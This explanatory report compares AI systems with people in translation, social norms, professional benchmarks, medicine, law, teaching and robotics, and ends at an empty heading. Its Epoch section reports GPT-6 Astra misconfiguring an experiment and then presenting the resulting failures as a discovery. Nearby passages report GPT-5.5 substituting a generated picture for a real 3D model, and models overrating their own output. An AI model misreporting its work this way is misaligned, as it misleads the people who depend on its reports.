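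languagehat (2025), in *More on AI Translation*, quotes an essay by Victoria Livingstone with an example of what a literary translator has to decide. The translator Daniel Hahn had to put the French line "T'es fatigué, toi?" into English. "Are you tired?" is correct, but the French also reveals that the person addressed is male, and that two characters who used to speak formally have become closer. English can't do both in three words, so the translator must decide what to keep and perhaps restore the rest elsewhere. No judge who marks errors in a single passage would notice whether this worked over a whole novel.

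No recent blind comparison of AI with published literary translations seems to have used professional translators as judges. The closest is WMT's Japanese to Chinese test, in which professional translators marked errors in two stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō and in other kinds of text. The human translation won overall. Ordinary readers also preferred human translations in the test with 8,000-word excerpts. AI has probably not surpassed good literary translators, though the evidence is thin and some of it is already old.

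Livingstone's essay also gives an example of simple words that are hard to translate for cultural reasons. She and a colleague once translated an American advertisement that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". The colleague, who came from Mexico City, found a literal version bizarre because the toy isn't an icon there as it is in the United States, so the two translators wrote "toys" instead. When Livingstone tried the line on ChatGPT in 2025, it translated "rubber duckies" literally.

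### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Knowing how people live includes knowing many unwritten rules. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 situations. A sample of 555 Americans, recruited online in January 2023 and balanced by age, gender, education and political views, each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each situation received about 40 ratings.

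The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each situation. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further off. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 99.5% of the participants, GPT-5 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 98.0%. This was fast progress. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had done worse than the average primary-school pupil on questions about social norms.

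However, the people and the models had different tasks. The participants gave their own opinions, and nobody asked them to guess the average. Suppose four people rate two situations, and a machine predicts their average:

| | Eating on a bus | Singing in a park | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean of the four | 5 | 6 | 0 |
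| Machine's prediction | 4.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The machine scores better than all four people, even though it got both averages wrong and none of them made a mistake. Each person's opinions differ from the group's in some way, and every difference counts as an error. Averaging cancels out much of this variation. The more people disagree, the easier it is for a decent estimate of the average to score better than all of them.

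The study's figures suggest that GPT-4.5 was roughly as accurate as the averaged answers of half a dozen Americans. The typical standard error of an average of 40 ratings was 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the mean, and the average of *n* people's ratings is about 1.6/√*n* away. This distance falls to 0.68, GPT-4.5's error, when *n* is between five and six.

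Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness report a shared standard, not a personal taste. That is partly true, but someone can know that most people mind a behaviour and still rate it as fine. The researchers themselves suggest a fairer test, in which people also predict the average.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, probably because people thought of hymn books and scripture. Claude and Gemini made the same error.

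All the judgments came from people in the United States, which English-language text describes in great detail. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the models might predict the norms of more distant societies less accurately.

### Tests of other cultures

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 2,610 practical questions from 51 countries and regions in 14 languages. For example, a model might have to choose flowers for a Chinese festival that the question doesn't name, so it has to work out the date and recall the custom before choosing. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%. Without web search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5.

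The team tried draft questions on three older models, asked people to make the easy ones harder, and dropped any question that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly. The score depends heavily on this selection, so it doesn't mean that AI fails at most everyday tasks abroad. The tested models date from August 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

*CulturALL* reports no human baseline, and it isn't obvious who should provide one. A Cambodian would probably do badly on the questions about Belarus. The fairest comparison would be with local people in each region, but the project had only 15 volunteer annotators for its 51 regions. Chinese annotators who had studied English, Spanish, Korean and Japanese handled the questions in those languages. Some of the material came from Chinese-language searches of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, so parts of the test may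 reflect what Chinese travellers notice about other countries.

Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's best score from 44.5% to 36.4%. Similarly, *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do better when a question is in the language of the culture it concerns. Testing a model's knowledge of Vietnam in English may therefore underestimate what it can tell a Vietnamese user.

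A human baseline exists for an older set of 1,696 questions about daily life in 45 regions, including food and greetings. People got 92.4% right, while GPT-4o, the best model at the time, got 61.5% on the hard version. Models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be different for newer models.

Developers often use the simpler method of translating an English exam. The most popular has been MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. About 28% of its questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and of those that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A model can therefore do well on the Swahili translation by knowing a lot about the United States.

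Cohere's *Global MMLU*, whose current short version covers 23 languages, marks culturally sensitive questions so that developers can score them separately. Model rankings change when only those questions count. The rankings compare models with one another, so they can't show whether any model matches local people. A leading model almost certainly knows more about *CulturALL*'s 51 regions combined than any one person does, but nobody has shown that it knows as much about each region as the people who live there.

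## Professional work

A client can compare a translation, budget, legal memo or floor plan with what another professional would have produced. Most jobs also include work that no single document shows, such as noticing a mistake in the instructions. Researchers have compared AI with professionals on finished documents, on whole freelance projects and on the ordinary work of one research organisation. AI has done best on the documents and worst when an employer judged the work by its own standard.

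### Finished documents

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published five for each occupation.

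The professional who wrote each task also completed it, producing work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. According to Gizmodo, other professionals from the same field then compared this work with an AI's version in a blind test and rated the AI's version as better, as good or worse. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, according to Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*.

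These figures count ties along with wins, so an AI can score above 50% and still lose more often than it wins. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost if fewer than 41.8% were ties. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4%, so it lost more often than it won, regardless of ties. AI therefore probably passed experienced professionals on this kind of task in late 2025, and the models of December 2026 are considerably stronger.

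OpenAI tested its own models against its competitors', but a competitor's model came first in the opening round, which is some reassurance against bias. Presentation is a bigger worry. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time on plain text, compared with 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Claude was especially good at formatting and layout, which may explain some of its success with the graders. Clients do care how a document looks, but a well-formatted spreadsheet can still contain errors.

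GDPval's tasks leave out part of the job, because someone has already defined each task and gathered what it requires. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher GDPval scores to go with real usefulness, but argue that because of this gap, even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job.

The improvement seems broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually on most tasks at once. They collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and found little evidence of sudden jumps.

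### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale built a much harder test, the Remote Labor Index, from jobs that clients had paid for. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio, game development and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The average project therefore took more than 25 hours and cost $600.

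An AI gets a client's brief and files for a freelance project and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's work, and the project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. The later scores in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers results up to July 2026.

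| System | Share of projects automated | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, which is almost the same. Because there are so few projects, the top score has a margin of error of about five points either way, but the rise since launch is far too large to be chance.

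GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons but automated 2.5% of the freelance projects. The projects take longer than most GDPval tasks, and many require drawing, modelling or sound-editing software, which AI systems still use clumsily.

One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client needed a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a picture attractive enough that a client who looked at nothing else might have paid for it, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

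An AI judge made much the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened and inspected the files, and set its acceptance threshold to match human judgments of earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Checking a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and turning it around, so an AI that can't do the work well is likely to be bad at checking it too.

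The systems scored low despite generous resources. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the drafts until they improved or the money ran out. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each accepted project would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer's fee, and the client would still have to sort the good projects from the bad. Actual costs were probably lower, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall fast.

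AI clearly does not outperform professional freelancers on whole projects. December 2026 models are newer than Fable 5 and probably do better, but they would need to more than triple its score to succeed on half of the projects.

### An employer's own standard

Employees need to know more than freelancers do about how an organisation likes things done, so the research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI recommended this approach because ordinary benchmarks were all running into similar limits.

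*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October version of Epoch's test used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded each result against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee who does that task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met every item.

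Despite the score of 65%, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An experiment like this can meet most items on a rubric, with working code and a clear write-up, and still reach a false conclusion.

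The unmet items may also be the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, which can be the part of the job that requires an expert.

A model's average score on a rubric can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes in full. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

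| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chances of a perfect result would be higher than these. But a model's average score can probably still rise a long way before the model finishes any task to the required standard, and a small further improvement can then make many tasks pass within a short time.

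Epoch removed making a basic chart from its set of tasks because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, but people still decide what the chart should show. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its house style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while a human designer drew something clean and simple.

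Removing the chart task also affects how to read the results. If Epoch drops tasks that AI can do, AI's failure on all the remaining ones is partly a result of that selection. It still shows that there are plenty of ordinary tasks AI can't do, but the number of tasks Epoch has dropped would be a better measure of progress.

In November Epoch tested newer models, and again none of the six met its employee standard on any task (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach parity with humans at analysing a data centre by another reasonable standard, that of a contractor Epoch might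 hire for a single job.

Epoch is one small organisation whose employees specialise in analysing AI. A company with more routine work might already have handed much more of it to AI.

### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by how long the tasks a model can finish would take a person. It published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), from the technology site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according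 to METR (2026).

The figure for a model is its time horizon, which METR works out in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and estimates the length where nobody succeeded.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. METR fits a curve to these results, on the assumption that the model succeeds less often as tasks get longer.
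4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person the time *t*, *H* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly the chance falls. When *t* equals *H*, the fraction is 1/2. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours and, for simplicity, *b* = 1. It has an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 10 hours, and a 99% chance only for tasks of about 24 minutes.

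A horizon of a week means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks like METR's that would take a person a week, though the model may finish them in an hour or two. It doesn't mean that the model will reliably complete any week of someone's work.

The exact numbers are also uncertain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's March 2026 time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. The tests then contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. The November update added longer tasks. Counting only people who succeeded also makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by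 less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how long tasks take humans against how difficult they are for AI. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

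Outside software, task length may not predict whether AI succeeds. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art or code that takes a person hours. A time horizon for professional work in general would therefore mean very little.

METR's update also included tasks that nobody can check automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. These findings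 are compatible if a design can be acceptable without being one that a researcher would want to use. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference. Projections from benchmark scores suggest that September's leading models could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The comparable task lengths for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is smaller when Naam compares the same models on benchmarks and real work, but the benchmark figures are still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

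Those ratios probably overstate the gap. The longer horizons are projections from a different index, not METR's measurements, and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone to fulfill. But even if Naam's matched comparison overstated the gap tenfold, benchmark horizons would still be three or four times as long as those for real work.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving at more than mathematics and coding, although people often conclude otherwise from such gaps. AI can be worse at work that is hard to check and still be getting better at it, and Todd thinks it is only a couple of years behind on such work. The movement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar fits this view, but it is a single step on a coarse scale, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

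### Medicine

Medicine has some of the best evidence about AI in a real workplace, because hospitals can run randomised trials and then see what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each breast X-ray, which is normal practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI program rated how suspicious each X-ray looked and marked places that deserved a closer look. Two radiologists then read the X-rays with the highest ratings, and one read the rest.

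The usual measure is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. The missed cancers are those that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and missed 82, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without AI, it found 262 and missed 93, a sensitivity of 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI. The cancer news site ecancer (2026) reports that, in interim results, radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

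Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings, and that second difference could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause trouble. Deaths would be a better measure, but they take many years to count.

The trial shows that one radiologist working with AI can do most of the work of two and find at least as many cancers. It didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the program reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

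### Law

In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the products scored between 74% and 78%. One of the four, ordinary ChatGPT, did about as well as the products built for lawyers. Each question stood alone, so the test did not measure how well the products can work out which questions to ask, which lawyers also have to do.

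APEX-Agents is closer to a lawyer's daily work. It gives AI long assignments of the kind found in law firms, banks and consultancies, where the relevant facts are spread across different documents and messages. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* reports that in January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash completed 24% of the assignments at the first attempt and GPT-5.2 completed 23%. GPT-5.2 had done very well on GDPval a month earlier.

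Late-2026 models almost certainly score considerably higher than 24%. These scores also show how often a model's answers met the benchmark's requirements, but not how often a lawyer's would have. AI is probably better than ordinary lawyers at answering a well-posed research question, but neither test shows that it could take over a case.

### Teaching

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 had conflicting results, even on whether the tutors help. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, found that using a Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and is more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained the most. Google was testing its own product, though in a randomised trial.

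*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains from using the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, so it is unsurprising that the gains resembled those from the site without one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course, for courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

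The teachers in Sierra Leone may explain some of the difference, because a teacher can make sure that pupils use the tutor and don't just ask it for answers. The trials also differed in age group, subject and country, so this is only a guess.

None of the three studies tested AI against a teacher, but a smaller Harvard experiment published in 2025 did. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in an interactive class, and the students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. But the course staff had designed the tutor and given it worked solutions, and it covered only two lessons. A large part of teaching is getting bored teenagers to do the work at all, and the AI tutor in Tennessee mostly failed at that.

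### AI alone and people using AI

Pairing a professional with AI often gives no better results than using the better of the two alone. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who had only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. It was better than the doctors at diagnosis, at least for written cases, but having access to it barely improved their scores.

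In the same year, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 such experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong moments. Most of the experiments concerned decisions, and the combination did better when the task was to create something.

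For a professional who wants to save time, the question is how quickly one can check the AI's work. Suppose a task takes *D* hours to do and an AI draft takes *C* hours to check. If the draft is good enough with probability *q*, and the professional otherwise starts again from nothing, the expected time is

*C* + (1 − *q*)*D*,

which is less than *D* only if *C* is less than *qD*. With GPT-5.2's 70.9% on GDPval, a seven-hour task is worth giving to the AI if checking takes less than about five hours. With Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a 25-hour project is worth it only if checking takes less than four. People can often repair a bad draft, which makes AI more useful than this, but they can also miss a mistake, which makes it less so.

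Using AI to check the work would save that effort, but it doesn't yet work well. The automated judge accepted more than twice as many freelance projects as human judges did, and in Epoch's November tests, models rated their own output above better human work.

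## Sport, physical skill and worship

Most of the professional work that researchers have tested AI on produces a digital file, while sport and housework also need a body. Robots have now run faster than any human and beaten professional table tennis players, but they still fail at chores that most adults do without thinking.

### Table tennis

A table tennis ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second, and a player often has less than a quarter of a second to respond. A Google DeepMind robot arm has played at the level of a decent amateur. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that it won all its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced players. The better intermediate players had found its weaknesses by the second game.

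Sony's robot Ace is much stronger. It is a jointed arm that slides on rails, and nine cameras around the court follow the ball, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). Like KataGo, Ace learns mostly by practising in software. A computer can apply the rules of Go exactly but can only approximate how a real ball flies, bounces and grips a racket. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that engineers corrected the simulation using shots from real matches, then retrained Ace in it. Ace therefore had to keep playing stronger people to learn how they play.

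In April 2025 Ace beat elite players but not professionals. A year later it had faced eight players with current or recent world rankings, in matches of up to three games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% | No |
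| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% | No |

Each percentage is based on only a few matches. Sony AI concludes that Ace consistently outperforms professionals, which fits the results against women much better than those against men. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She also asked whether anyone could beat it, and Ono had beaten it seven weeks earlier, though Ace may have improved in between.

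Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, count nine professionals and eight defeats, probably because Shiomi played on two days. They also list some exceptions to the official rules. For safety, the players did not change ends. Ace served with one hand, which the rules allow only for players who cannot use both because of a disability, and a machine supplied the ball. A few games ended 11–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead.

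These exceptions probably decided few matches. It matters more that the players were playing Ace for the first time, since people found weaknesses in both DeepMind's robot and KataGo after studying them. Shiomi, the only player who returned for a second day, did no better, but one player is little evidence. Ace is probably better than professional women ranked around 30th in the world, at least when they first play it. It has not surpassed professional men, and it has not played anyone currently in the men's or women's top 20.

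Humanoid robots are far behind Ace. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic table tennis champion Ding Ning. But a rival team's leader told 新京报 (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026) that Ding was feeding it balls to keep the rally going, although some went much wider than those it had trained on. In a tennis exhibition at the same event, another robot fell on its back after a high ball from Zheng Jie, but got up within seconds and kept playing, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026).

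### Running

Beijing's E-Town half-marathon has included a robot race alongside the human one since 2025. In the first year, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, more than an hour and a half longer than the men's winner.

At a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026, the winning robot, a Lightning built by the phone maker Honor, finished in 50:26, several minutes faster than the men's world record. The human winners ran a parallel course of the same length in 1:07:47 and 1:18:06, according to iRunFar's *2026 Beijing E-Town Half Marathon* (2026).

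Another Lightning finished sooner, in 48:19, but a person steered it by remote control. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This raised 48:19 to about 57:59, so the robot that had steered itself won. *Humanoid Robot Sprints Past Human Half-Marathon World Record* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the robots steered themselves. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

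Sprinting improved just as fast. In August a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Reuters, *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m*, 2026). Part of the improvement came from changes to the robots' bodies, such as the 10 centimetres Honor added to its robot's legs before the games (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (Smith, 2026) describes a record-breaking robot that ran into a wall instead of stopping.

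Cars were faster than any sprinter more than a century ago, so these times alone show little about AI. But machines have only recently been able to keep their balance on two legs at such speeds and find their own way around a 21-kilometre course.

### Housework, cooking and craft

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put robots' success rate on real household tasks at about 12%. However, eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities on which the best team had achieved 12.4%.

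*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of BEHAVIOR used in its 2026 contest. It has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base has to work from its own cameras and its sense of where its joints are. It succeeds only if it meets every goal of the task within one and a half times the average time taken by people operating the same simulated robot by remote control. Those people usually needed about six minutes.

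| System | Tasks completed in full | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, on 50 tasks | 12.4% | Organisers |
| 2026 ninth place | 27.3% | Its developers |
| System using GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per task | 37% | Its developers |
| 2026 second place | 41.2% | Organisers |
| A²-MEAS, a system from Shanghai | 45.4% | Its developers |

The success rate had therefore more than tripled in a year, although the 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their second-placed robot met 61.5% of the goals on average, counting partial successes. This implies that when the robot failed, it had usually met about a third of the goals, so it was often far from finishing. The contest provides no human success rate, but people can demonstrate the chores that the robots still fail.

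General models have begun to help. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks, where it met 64% of the goals, compared with 11% for their specially trained model. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap exaggerates its advantage. Astra is also slow, and the other Astra system in the table needed more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation, according to He and colleagues.

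Results with physical robots are patchier. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that the control model underlying its A²-MEAS system succeeded in 58% of attempts at 12 tabletop tasks, such as storing objects and preparing food. The system also made pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on real robots and found that laundry was among the most advanced household tasks. One company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were acceptable. Another company reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans, but its robots were several times slower than people.

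Cooking was much less advanced. Robots had fried meat and made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made a whole pasta dish or a salad, apart from specialised kitchen appliances. In one demonstration, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Handicraft was at a similar stage. A robot from Berkeley could hold the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person drove all the screws, and robots that laced shoes took four or five times as long as a person. The field moves quickly, and a robot may well have cooked a pasta dish in the ten months since. But nothing in the newer results suggests that robots can match an ordinary home cook, let alone a chef or a cabinetmaker.

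Robots have performed dance and music, but hardly anyone has compared them with human performers. Unitree's humanoids danced with handkerchiefs on China's New Year television gala in 2025, following a set routine. In 2023 a robot called EveR 6 conducted the National Orchestra of Korea. It copied a conductor's gestures accurately but could not hear the orchestra, so it could not respond when the players did something unexpected. Player pianos have reproduced great pianists' performances for more than a century, so the difficult part for a robot musician is probably adjusting to other players and a particular hall.

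### Why a strange kitchen is harder than a running track

Ace, a table tennis robot, shows that machines can be precise as well as strong and fast. Mukai and colleagues aimed to place its racket within 4 millimetres of the right point, during swings faster than any movement needed to fold a shirt. Ace's control is superb, but it plays in a setting that its engineers know completely, where the table size and ball weight never change and nine fixed cameras track the ball.

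A home differs from this in several ways, including how much error a task allows. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Simulators also reproduce the forces involved in gripping less reliably than movement across a floor, so a robot trained in simulation is more likely to have learned something false about gripping a wet plate than about moving down a corridor.

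Homes also vary, and their contents change when someone buys new pans or lets porridge dry in a bowl. A factory can arrange its equipment to suit a robot, but few people would redesign their kitchen for one. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations used the kinds of objects, and often the kinds of places, on which the robots had trained. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions.

During a long chore, unlike a sprint, a robot has to keep track of what it has already done. He and colleagues explain that the same view can require different actions at different stages. For example, a closed fridge looks much the same before and after the robot puts the milk away. Their system therefore uses images from the previous two seconds and a separate estimate of how far the task has progressed.

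A mistake also changes the situation the robot faces. In the coffee test, the edge of the filter could slip below the rim of the cup, and pushing it down again might wedge it there. When the robot simply retried after failing at either of two filter steps, it succeeded 14% of the time at one and 8% at the other. After training to use the history of the failed attempt, it succeeded 94% and 82% of the time. These tests covered only two kinds of failure, but in both, the robot did much better when it changed its second attempt in response to the first.

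Finally, robots have less data to learn from than language models, which can train on billions of pages that people have already written. Someone has to produce each robot demonstration with a physical robot or a detailed simulation. The BEHAVIOR contest supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, roughly one person's working year. The contest's scores have improved rapidly, which suggests that the shortage of data will not keep robots worse than humans at housework for long.

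### When the person is part of the activity

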